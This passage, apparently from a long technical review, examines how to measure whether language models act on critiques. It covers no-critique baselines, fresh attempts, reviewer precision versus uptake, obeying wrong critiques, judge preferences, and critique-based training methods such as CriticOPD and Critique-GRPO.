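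These scores measure overall writing quality, so they don't show how many of the critic's points the policy addressed. Kim and colleagues measured that separately with a critique-adherence score. A model judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision. It then rates from 1 to 10 whether the revision addresses the main requests, adopts them completely, interprets them correctly and makes more than cosmetic changes.

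In a test on 1,000 writing tasks, giving the same critique to a larger policy raised adherence by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Using a larger critic changed adherence by only −0.2 to +0.04 points, although the judge rated the larger critics' feedback as better. In one case, a small critic recommended adding a rival character and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the policy made most of the changes (adherence 8.75). When a larger critic recommended redesigning the story's symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together, the same policy adopted only parts of the plan (adherence 3.50).

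The adherence score has no baseline from revisions written without a critique. A larger policy may have made more of the requested changes because it follows critiques better, or because it would have made them anyway. Kim and colleagues had already produced revisions under all four conditions in their other test. Rating all of those revisions for adherence to the draft's own critique would have shown how many of the requested changes depended on the policy seeing that critique.

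### Starting again instead of revising

A critique can beat all of these controls and still be a poor use of computing time. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes an answer, then critiques and rewrites it three times. This takes seven calls to the model, so comparing the final answer with the first alone is unfair. The paper instead compares it with the most common answer from independent attempts that use the same amount of computation. According to the paper's full title, repeated sampling did better for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

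A fresh attempt also frees the policy from its draft. *Falsification, Not Exposure*, by İşcan (2026), separates the two effects in programming. It used 290 combinations of a task and a small model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each arm then had four more attempts, with these results:

- **The failed program alone:** 8 solved
- **The failed program and generic remarks:** 11 solved
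- **The failed program and facts from running it:** 26 solved
- **No program and no feedback:** 26 solved

The totals for the first two arms follow from the differences that İşcan reports. The facts led to 15 more solutions than generic remarks in the same format (p = 0.004). But seeing the failed program did enough harm to cancel that benefit, so the model would have done equally well by starting again. A comparison with unaided revision would have shown a large gain from feedback, but not that starting again would have worked equally well.

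İşcan cautions that the tie doesn't prove the two methods equivalent, and that generic remarks did better than the facts in a small separate sample. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found even less benefit from feedback. The gain from informative feedback over an uninformative placebo was 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was statistically significant. At the two smaller sizes, starting again beat the placebo by 6 to 7 points.

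All of these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be better at setting aside a bad draft. Programs also have tests that can pick out a successful attempt, whereas in open-ended writing someone has to choose among the fresh attempts. The comparison is fair only if that person chooses without using the critique.

This control works poorly with planted errors. If Gemini answers the original question again, it is unlikely to repeat an error that the researchers inserted into someone else's answer, so fresh attempts would probably score well, but only because the draft was artificial. The test is fairer when the policy wrote the drafts itself.

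*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques with fresh attempts for agents that act in simulated environments. Its method, ECHO, trains a policy and a critic together. The agent first attempts a task, such as buying a product that meets a customer's requirements in a simulated shop (WebShop) or carrying out a scientific experiment (SciWorld). It then makes eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. The table shows how much the average reward increased from the first attempt.

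| Environment | Stage of training | Without a critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

As the researchers describe the method, the agent doesn't see its first attempt again in either arm, so the critique is the only difference between the arms. The control repeats the first attempt under the same conditions and averages the results, so its expected gain is zero. It rules out lucky sampling, but it can't show what the agent would have fixed if it had reviewed its own attempt.

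The critic also had information that the agent lacked. Its prompt contained the official scoring rules, the score of the first attempt, and an instruction to give one or two general suggestions without specific details. The critiques may therefore have helped by passing on what the scorer rewards. If so, a critique of another attempt in the same environment might have worked almost as well. Shuffling the critiques between attempts would have tested this, and withholding the score from the critic would have shown how much the scoring information contributed.

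### Judging every arm against the same critique

Addressed rates are comparable across arms only if the judge checks every revision against the draft's original critique, whatever critique the policy received. Suppose the original critique says that a report gives the wrong date for a treaty, and the generic critique asks for clearer writing. If the judge checks the generic arm against the generic critique, almost any tidy revision will pass, even if the date is still wrong. In the shuffled arm, checking against the critique the policy received would measure how often the policy follows irrelevant advice, which is useful to know but doesn't provide a baseline.

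The critic should also write the critique before anyone produces the revisions. A critic who has seen a revision may unintentionally describe the faults that the revision happened to fix.

The judge shouldn't know which arm a revision comes from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the same judge prompt in both arms, describing the comment as the user's feedback on the draft. They also told the policies not to mention that the answer was a revision. This instruction removes obvious clues such as "I've restored the WHERE clause, as you asked", but subtler ones remain, such as wording repeated from the critique. An evaluator can check for these by asking a few readers to guess the arm. If the readers do much better than chance, the judge may be able to tell too.

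The arms also need the same rule for unclear cases. Fresh attempts often won't contain the passage the critic complained about, so the judge will probably mark more of them unclear. Dropping those cases would mean comparing the arms on different sets of issues. An evaluation can instead keep every issue in every arm and report the gain twice, counting unclear cases first as addressed and then as not addressed, to show whether the result depends on them.

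## Whether addressing a critique makes the answer better

A gain over the no-critique baseline shows that the critique led to fixes the policy would not have made alone, but not that the user ends up with a better answer. For that, the critique must be right, the policy must change its answer in response, the change must resolve the issue, and the answer as a whole must improve.

Each event can occur without the next. In an invented example, a policy summarises a company's annual report and writes that profit rose by 12%. A reader replies that revenue rose by 12% and profit fell by 3%.

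- **The critique is right, but the policy changes nothing.** It thanks the reader and returns the same summary.
- **The policy changes the answer, but the issue remains.** The summary now says that profit rose by 3%.
- **The policy resolves the issue, but the answer gets worse.** The profit figure is right, but the policy has cut the only paragraph about the company's debts.

The reader may also be wrong. If profit did rise by 12%, a policy that makes the requested change adds an error to a correct summary. A judge who checks only whether the change was made will still count the critique as addressed.

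The losses at each step compound. Suppose 90% of critiques are right, the policy acts on 80% of those, 75% of its changes resolve the issue, and 90% of those fixes improve the answer. The addressed rate for correct critiques is then 60% (0.80 × 0.75), but only 49% of all critiques lead to a better answer by this route.

### Correct warnings that change nothing

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured several of these steps separately on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role and compared two ways of organising the work. In a pipeline, a planner breaks down the problem, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with advice. In a group discussion, three copies of the model work on one shared answer and submit it only when all three approve. Another copy marks the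 answers right or wrong using the reference answer.

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise. When it asked for a revision, the answer really was wrong 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. Yet the discussion solved more problems. To find out why, the researchers defined three rates:

- **Neglect rate:** among cases where the first answer was wrong, the share in which the answer was the same after the review.
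- **Coupling rate:** among requests to revise a wrong answer, the share after which the next answer was different.
- **Reviewer-guided repair rate:** among wrong answers that the reviewer rejected, the share that were right by the end of the review.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Coupling | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

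In one case, the pipeline's reviewer supplied a corrected answer, and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

The coupling rate differs from an addressed rate because it counts any new answer, including a different wrong one, and counts a request as useful whenever the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer's reason was mistaken. Part of the gap also comes from the rules, which let the executor keep its answer but don't let the participants in the discussion submit one until everybody approves.

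The neglect rate, as calculated, includes wrong answers that the reviewer approved, even though the executor had no critique to neglect in those cases. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, so such answers could make up as much as half of the pipeline's neglect rate.

Wrong first answers that changed during the review usually stayed wrong, with 21% ending up right in the pipeline and 35% in the discussion. The pipeline repaired 5.1% of rejected wrong answers but 11.0% of all wrong answers. If both figures cover the same cases, it corrected approved wrong answers much more often than rejected ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

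Greater uptake also introduced more errors. The discussion turned 6.5% of its right first answers into wrong ones, compared with 3.5% in the pipeline. Net of these errors, the review raised the share of right answers by 6.7 percentage points in the discussion and 5.8 in the pipeline. The difference is small, so uptake alone seems to explain little of the discussion's lead in accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then tried to make the executor attend more closely to the reviewer's advice. In one variant of the pipeline, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ..." before giving its next answer. In another, the researchers put the advice directly in the executor's working context instead of in a separate advice field.

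| Version of the pipeline | Neglect | Coupling | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Spoken acknowledgment required | 79.2% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Advice placed in the working context | 69.8% | 22.7% | 86.3% |

Requiring an acknowledgment of the critique made all the results worse. The researchers suggest that the acknowledgment gave the executor an easy way to comply without changing its answer. They tested only one wording, so another might work better.

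The last variant did better than the acknowledgment version on all three measures. It also solved slightly more problems than the original pipeline, but acted on fewer valid warnings. Uptake and accuracy diverged even more clearly in a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, on 835 problems. The discussion had much higher coupling than the pipeline (74.2% versus 9.2%) but solved fewer of the problems (58.7% versus 65.6%).

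### Ten rounds of well-informed feedback

A policy might ignore a reviewer because reviewers are often wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by giving the critic the correct answer. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a worked solution where one existed, and explained the error. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The model then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

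The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), two broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. One kind of multiplication used ordinary arithmetic, and the other applied base-16 rules to numbers that looked like ordinary decimals.

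Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated what a model would score if it used all the feedback it received, allowing for some of that feedback being poor. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below this estimate on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Both Claude models came close to a perfect score on ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% on the base-16 version.

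Detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than with feedback stating only that the answer was wrong. On GPQA, it raised the score to 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

To find out why some problems remained unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the failures of two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet into three classes. *Feedback resistance* meant the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't incorporate it. *Feedback quality* meant the feedback was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant. *Other* covered cases such as an ambiguous question or a correct answer in the wrong format.

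| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Human annotators agreed with 96% of the o4-mini labels they checked. But some of the percentages may be based on very few problems. For example, the 85.7% for GPQA could be six cases out of seven.

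"Resistance" also covers several kinds of failure. A model that is told its derivative is wrong may correct the derivative and then make a new mistake, or it may interpret the correction correctly but be unable to carry it out. In either case, the final answer is still wrong, although a judge might count the comment as addressed. The multiple-choice exams provide better evidence of actual resistance. A model that tried a new option after each failure would soon find the right one, but the models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong.

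Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations and found little support for any of them:

- **Overconfidence.** The average probability a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict whether it would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Models were no more resistant on questions about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, which they had probably met more often in training.
- **Complexity.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had minimal correlation with resistance.
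- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

These tests rule out simple relationships, but word probabilities and page views are only rough measures of confidence and familiarity. The researchers say they have no definite explanation.

They also tried to stop the models from repeating their old answers. Making the output more random in each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

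The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Yang and colleagues used a somewhat newer model in their 2026 experiments, and the executor still left many answers unchanged after valid warnings. However, their reviewer didn't know the correct answer, so those experiments don't repeat this test.

### Fixed answers that judges don't prefer

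Critiques can raise the score of a whole answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, one round of feedback improved the average score in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. These gains look more impressive because the critic saw the scoring criteria before choosing which weaknesses to raise, and because the main comparison is with the first answer rather than an unaided second attempt.

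Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions written with and without feedback, and their judge often preferred the ones written without it. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the conversation and both revisions in random order, then chose the better one or declared a tie. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, it chose the version written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version written with feedback 27.2% of the time. On real feedback, it favoured the version written without feedback for both policies, even though feedback had raised both addressed rates.

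This preference could be reasonable when both revisions fix the fault. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision written with feedback fixed it and the other did not.

| Faults and policy | Cases | Preferred the fixed revision | Preferred the unfixed revision | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
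| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

On planted errors, the judge recognised most of Qwen3-8B's successful fixes but did little better than chance on Gemini 3 Flash's. The researchers think this is because models struggle to judge errors they can't fix. The judge, a stronger model related to Gemini 3 Flash, also has trouble with the errors Gemini missed, but it can easily detect many of the ones Qwen3-8B missed.

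In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could correct the same error unaided, but only 72.2% where it had needed feedback. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose the fixed version 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the stronger Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also argue that the judge rewards style. They had a model classify what each revision improved. Revisions made with feedback improved content, such as facts and logic, more often, while those made without it contained more changes to tone and formatting. When Gemini revised its failed answers again, there were 123 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the answer. The judge preferred the fixed version in 34.2% of them.

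Another of their results supports the explanation that style and other differences distract the judge. When the judge compared a sound answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the sound one 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error. At that rate, it would miss only about 30 of the 2,000 planted errors. Even if all 30 were among Gemini's 205 cases, the judge would still have detected the other 175 (85%) when nothing else differed. Yet it chose the fixed revision in only 54.6% of the 205 cases. The judge can apparently detect most of these errors, but it overlooks them or gives them too little weight when two rewritten answers differ in many other ways.

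The results for real feedback are much less certain. The label "fixed" also comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, under a different prompt, and its agreement with people on real feedback was poor (kappa of 0.24). Selecting the cases in which one revision passed and the other failed makes this worse, because the judge's mistakes are concentrated in those cases. In an invented example, a policy fixes the fault in both revisions in 700 of 1,000 cases, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of fixed revisions. About 33 cases will appear to have been fixed only with feedback. Both revisions in these cases fixed the fault, so the judge could reasonably prefer either.

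The comparison prompt also left out the user's feedback. A judge can recognise a dangerous database command without that feedback, but needs it to detect that a user wanted a different example or had already tried the suggested solution. Some of the 62.8% may therefore be sensible choices given what the prompt contained.

The researchers had no human verdicts to compare with. In a small trial, people had great difficulty comparing such long and varied answers. The planted-error results are still a good reason not to judge whether a critique worked by overall preference.

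### Obeying wrong critiques

An addressed rate usually counts a requested change as a success whether or not the request was sensible, so a model that makes every requested change gets the highest score. In a hypothetical test with 80 valid critiques and 20 invalid ones, a model that acted on all 100 would score 100%, while one that acted on only the valid critiques would score 80%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
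|---|---|---|
| Valid critiques addressed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Invalid critiques obeyed | 19 of 20 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Combined addressed rate | 95% | 74% |
| Faults fixed minus faults introduced | 57 | 70 |

Policy A has the higher combined rate but leaves the user worse off. Reporting separate rates for valid and invalid critiques shows this. Both rates are needed, since a policy that never changes anything acts on no invalid critiques but also acts on no valid ones.

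Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded both kinds of outcome on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer that wasn't given the correct answer then accepted or rejected the solution. After a rejection, Gemini received its solution and the reviewer's critique and revised once. The reviewers were Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

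| What happened after a rejection | Gemini's answer was wrong (reviewer: Gemini) | Gemini's answer was right (reviewer: Gemini) | Gemini's answer was wrong (reviewer: gpt-oss-20b) | Gemini's answer was right (reviewer: gpt-oss-20b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to the right answer | 9 | – | 12 | – |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 23 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kept the same answer | 9 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 18 | 27 | 1 |

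When Gemini reviewed its own work, it caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Review by gpt-oss-20b raised final accuracy to 64%, compared with 58% for self-review. Self-review was not significantly better than no review, and the difference between the two reviewers wasn't significant either. Llama rejected two answers, and neither rejection changed the result.

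Under self-review, Gemini changed its answer after 35 of the 59 rejections (59%). It changed 32 of the 41 rejected answers that were wrong (78%) but only 3 of the 18 that were right (17%).

All three changes to right answers produced wrong ones. This was inevitable because each problem has a single correct number, though Tanveer presents it as evidence of the harm done by false rejections. The 15 right answers that Gemini kept after a false rejection are more informative. If Gemini had changed those too, accuracy under self-review would have been 43%, below the 52% without any review.

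Tanveer attributes the unchanged answers to Gemini's tendency to keep its earlier answer when revising. Gemini may also have worked through the problem again and reached the same result, which is more likely for problems it can solve. An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the critique or checked it and disagreed.

The study is small. Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to keep the reviews within a provider's limits, so some of the false rejections may have happened because a solution's opening steps were missing. Tanveer also did not test Gemini revising without a critique, so some of the 12 repairs credited to gpt-oss-20b might have happened on a second attempt anyway.

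The much larger experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the same tension between accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. When reviewers wrongly rejected a correct answer, the pipeline still had the right answer at the end of the review 92% of the time, and the discussion 71%. Combining these figures with the reviewers' precision gives the approximate effect of 1,000 requests to revise:

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
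|---|---|---|
| Requests about wrong answers | 861 | 644 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 44 | 184 |
| Requests about right answers | 139 | 356 |
| Right answers ruined | 11 | 104 |
| Net gain | 33 | 80 |

The discussion still fixes more answers than it makes worse, but the harm offsets more than half of the gain. With less accurate reviewers, the same willingness to change would make more answers worse than it fixed.

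To report the two rates separately, an evaluator has to know which critiques are valid, which is easy when the evaluator has planted the errors. If the evaluator deletes the WHERE clause from a correct SQL answer, the critique "You forgot the WHERE clause" is true of the damaged answer and false of the original, so the evaluator can give the policy the same critique on both. A policy that uses critiques well will restore the clause in the damaged answer and leave the original unchanged, ideally explaining that the clause is already there.

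### Counting only repairs that leave a sound answer

A stricter measure requires the final revision to be good. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied one in *RINI* to research proposals written by language models. They studied one fault, claiming credit for an established idea. One proposal presented as new a search method that compares the words of a query with the words of a passage, although an earlier system called ColBERT already used it. A good revision credits ColBERT and keeps the planned experiments, since a study can be worthwhile without inventing its method.

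Even when a model was shown the earlier paper while writing the proposal, it usually failed to credit it properly. Human annotators examined 175 proposals written this way. The model identified the paper as relevant in 137 of them but correctly credited it with the idea in only 61. In 71 proposals, the model claimed some other feature as its new contribution, but the same paper already covered that feature in 37 of those.

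An overall score was also a poor guide to whether a proposal had weakened the disputed claim. The researchers used a model to add up all the excessive claims of novelty in each proposal, then compared changes in this total with human judgments of whether the proposal had weakened its claim to the disputed idea. The two agreed in 91 of 175 cases (52%). A proposal can give up one claim and exaggerate another, which leaves the total unchanged.

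Du and colleagues then tested three ways of revising 360 proposals. In *Self-Revision*, the model was told which contribution was under review but didn't receive the earlier paper. In *Retrieve-and-Revise*, it received the relevant excerpt, was told that the paper had established the idea, and rewrote the proposal. Their own method, *RINI*, used the same evidence. It linked each disputed claim to a passage in the earlier paper, checked whether the proposal's remaining claims of novelty were correct, and then made at most four local edits.

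Five annotators judged the 1,080 revisions without knowing which method had produced them. A revision counted as a successful repair only if it resolved the problem with the claimed contribution, introduced no new error of that kind, and kept the useful research content. The first two columns below cover the 240 proposals that annotators had consistently judged to need correction, and the other two cover all 360 proposals.

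| Method | Credited the earlier work correctly | Successful repair | Revisions with a new error | Revisions that kept the technical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Revision | 12.0% | 11.7% | 16 | 359 |
| Retrieve-and-Revise | 53.2% | 39.1% | 29 | 344 |
| RINI | 75.3% | 72.2% | 0 | 358 |

The column on crediting earlier work is close to an ordinary addressed rate, because it records whether the revision made the correction that the evidence called for. The stricter measure lowers RINI's result by three points and Retrieve-and-Revise's by 14, widening the gap from 22 points to 33. An evaluator who checked only the disputed claim would have underestimated this gap.

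Every failed repair by Retrieve-and-Revise still needed correction in how it described its contribution, so the stricter outcome does not mainly penalise lost content. The model often credited the earlier paper for the disputed idea but presumably still claimed too much elsewhere.

RINI introduced no new errors partly because it changes little text and keeps the original proposal if its edits break the limits on size and location. This design makes sense for correcting a claim, but it would not suit a critique that calls for a new structure or a different argument.

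Only one annotator judged each revision, and these judgments are hard to make consistently. Annotators assessed the original proposal again each time they judged a revision of it, and for 88 of the 360 originals, the assessment made alongside the RINI revision differed from the one made alongside the Retrieve-and-Revise version. Excluding those 88 proposals reduced RINI's lead in the share of revisions that needed no further correction only slightly, from 32 to 31 percentage points. RINI's lead was smaller in a recheck of one proposal for each of the 30 research topics, where 24 of its revisions needed no further correction, compared with 19 for Retrieve-and-Revise.

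The critique was also correct by design, because the researchers chose earlier papers that had established the disputed ideas. RINI has to find a supporting passage before it credits an idea to an earlier paper, which might help it reject a false claim of overlap. Testing that would require pairing some proposals with papers that only appear to cover the same idea.

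## Whether training taught the policy to use critiques

Suppose a policy resolves 60% of issues before training on critiques and 75% afterwards. It is tempting to conclude that training taught it to use critiques, meaning that it now acts more successfully on a critique it has never seen before. Other changes could produce the same rise:

- **A more capable policy.** The policy may now fix more faults on a second attempt, with or without a critique.
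- **Different drafts.** If the trained policy revises its own new drafts, the critic raises different issues, which may be easier to fix.
- **A different critic.** Some methods, such as ECHO, train the critic along with the policy, so the critiques may have become easier to follow.
- **More rewriting.** A policy that changes more of every draft will make more of the requested changes by accident.
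- **Revisions fitted to the judge.** If training rewards the judge's "yes", the policy may learn what the judge accepts instead of what the critic wanted.

### A changed mix of issues

Differences between drafts matter because a system can be far better at fixing some kinds of issue than others. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances. The agent could rewrite the text, edit code and run new experiments. A separate AI reviewer read each new version without seeing the earlier ones, and its review guided the next round of revision.

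The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85.3%), such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself (11.1%), such as a lack of novelty. Its overall rate was 77.4% (130 of 168). If the two kinds had been equally common, the same success rates would have given an overall rate of 48.2%. If a policy's drafts shifted from that even mix to the study's mix, its overall rate would therefore rise by 29 points even if it got no better at fixing either kind.

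Neither mix of execution and idea weaknesses is a natural standard. Vats and colleagues also had a Gemini model classify the criticisms of 500 other rejected ICLR papers. The model attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea, and 17% to both. If there were 48 weaknesses in execution for every 35 in the idea, the agent's rate would be 54%.

The rate for ideas is low partly because the agent was instructed to keep each paper's central contribution and to record a concern as unresolved if only a new contribution would settle it. With only 18 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%. The paper also gives no rule for when a weakness counts as resolved.

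Reporting a separate rate for each kind of issue reduces the problem, but the mix of issues within a broad category can still change unnoticed. For example, "weaknesses in execution" includes both spelling mistakes and missing experiments.

### Testing the policy before and after training

Using the same drafts and critiques before and after training is safer. The evaluator collects drafts and has a critic write the critiques. The policies from before and after training then each revise every draft twice, once with the critique and once without it. The judge labels all four sets of revisions against the same critiques and isn't told which set a revision belongs to.

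Here is an invented result for 1,000 issues:

| | Without the critique | With the critique | Gain from the critique | Share of otherwise unresolved issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| After training | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 37.5% |

The last column assumes that the critique never stops the policy from fixing an issue it would have fixed alone. Before training, the policy leaves 600 issues unresolved without the critique and fixes 200 of them with it. After training, it leaves 400 unresolved without the critique and fixes 150 of those with it.

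Each figure supports a different conclusion:

- **The addressed rate rises from 60% to 75%.** Users who report faults get more of them fixed, but the rise doesn't show why.
- **The no-critique baseline rises from 40% to 60%.** The policy has become better at fixing faults unaided. This improvement is larger than the whole rise in the addressed rate.
- **The gain falls from 20 points to 15.** Each critique is now worth less on average. That doesn't mean the policy uses critiques less well, because there are fewer faults left for them to fix.
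- **The share of otherwise unresolved issues that gets fixed rises from 33% to 37.5%.** The policy may have become slightly better at using critiques when it needs them.

The last conclusion is tentative because the rise of four points has a margin of error of about six points, even if all the issues are independent. The two shares also describe different sets of issues, and the 400 that the trained policy still misses are probably harder than the 600 it missed before training.

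Suppose all 400 were among the original 600, and the policy has learned to fix the other 200 unaided. Before training, the policy fixed 200 issues with the critique. If 120 of those were among the 200 easier issues, it fixed only 80 of the 400 harder ones, or 20%, and the rise to 37.5% is a large improvement. If only 40 were among the easier issues, it fixed 160 of the harder ones, or 40%, and its use of critiques has become slightly worse. To find out which is true, the evaluator can take the issues that both versions miss unaided and compare how many each version fixes with the critique.

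The choice of drafts can favour either the trained or the untrained policy. If the untrained policy wrote all the drafts, the trained policy has to revise text that it might never produce. Evaluators can test whether this matters by having both policies revise the same two sets of drafts, one written by each policy.

The comparison also can't show that critiques were the useful part of the training, because any further training might have helped. A second policy, trained for as long on the same tasks but without critiques, would test this. Additional conditions can separate the other explanations:

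| Condition | Result that would count against better use of critiques |
|---|---|
| Critiques by a critic that took no part in training | The improvement disappears, so the policy has probably learned one critic's habits |
| Kinds of issue that didn't come up in training | The improvement disappears, so the policy has learned particular repairs |
| Shuffled critiques | The policy resolves as many more of the draft's real issues as it does with the right critique |
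| Wrong critiques | The policy obeys more of them, so it has become more compliant |
| Labels from people or a new judge | The improvement disappears, so the policy has learned to satisfy the original judge |

### How training uses critiques

Three recent methods use critiques in reinforcement learning or a closely related form of training. They build on techniques that train a policy on its own answers. In GRPO, the most common of these techniques, the policy writes a group of answers to one question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

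Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on logic puzzles, mathematics and story writing. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. In the simplest version of the training, multi-turn GRPO, the policy answers, reads a critique and answers again, and training rewards both answers. Song and colleagues note that this objective would still work if the critique were meaningless text, because the policy could earn its reward while ignoring the critique.

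They wanted better first answers, so they added a step they call self-distillation:

1. The policy answers a question several times, and the critic comments on each answer.
2. The policy writes a second answer to each critique.
3. Training compares the score of each second answer with the average score of the first answers.
4. If the second answer scored higher, training makes the policy more likely to give it in response to the question alone, without the first answer or the critique.

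The comparison in step 3 lets the policy learn even when good critiques make every second answer right. Suppose 2 of 8 first answers are right and all 8 second answers are right. If the second answers were compared only with each other, they would all be average and the policy would learn nothing from them. Step 3 compares them with the first answers' average of 0.25 instead, so each one counts as 0.75 better.

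In another version, feedback modelling, the policy practises predicting the critic's words as well as answering questions.

Critique-GRPO, the method in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses critiques only when every answer in a group is wrong. The policy revises each answer using its critique, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. Training treats each revision as an answer to the original question and gives extra weight to words the policy was unlikely to write on its own.

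CriticOPD, from *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), starts from distillation instead of GRPO. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a small student model writes a solution, and training moves each of its word choices towards what a stronger teacher model would choose at that point. This works poorly after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue the faulty reasoning. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it took over near the end of a wrong solution. But the teacher could still spot errors, and 73% to 81% of those it listed were real.

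In CriticOPD, the teacher sees the correct answer and writes a critique of each of the student's wrong solutions. The student keeps its solution up to the last error and rewrites the rest after seeing the critique. The teacher, which also sees the critique, then rates each word of the rewrite, and the student learns to write those words without seeing the critique.

### Absorbing a critique's lesson

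These methods are mainly meant to produce *absorption*, in which the policy writes a better first draft and the critique is no longer necessary. Song and colleagues give examples from a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a grid. Early in training, the policy answered that a grid had no solution. The critic listed the squares on a valid path, and the policy converted them into the right moves. Near the end of training, the policy solved another such puzzle on its first attempt.

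Absorption, in which the policy learns to avoid faults in its first drafts, can lower the addressed rate. In an invented example, a critic finds 300 issues in 100 drafts, and the policy resolves 180 (60%). After training, the same critic finds 100 issues in 100 new drafts on similar tasks, and the policy resolves 50 (50%). The rate has fallen, but so has the number of issues left after revision, from 120 to 50. To measure absorption, an evaluator should use the same critic to count issues in first drafts before and after training.

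The main results of all three papers are for answers written without outside critiques, so they measure absorption. CriticOPD raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six mathematics benchmarks to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. Critique-GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 47.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for the best baseline that used only numerical rewards.

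The specific advice in the critiques explains only part of these gains. When the CriticOPD student received only the generic message "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it.", it averaged 52.9%, keeping about 60% of the improvement over ordinary distillation. The generic version still benefited from the critic, because the student started its rewrite after the last error the critic had found.

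The generic message also leaves out the correct answer, which CriticOPD's normal feedback includes. With one training run each, critiques without the answer led to an average of 53.7%, compared with 53.1% for the generic message. That difference is barely larger than the usual variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of detail. Their method averaged 44.6% with critiques that said only that an answer was incorrect, 2.5 points lower than with step-by-step critiques. When they added the parts of the method one at a time, critiques and one randomly chosen revision raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely words added 3.1.

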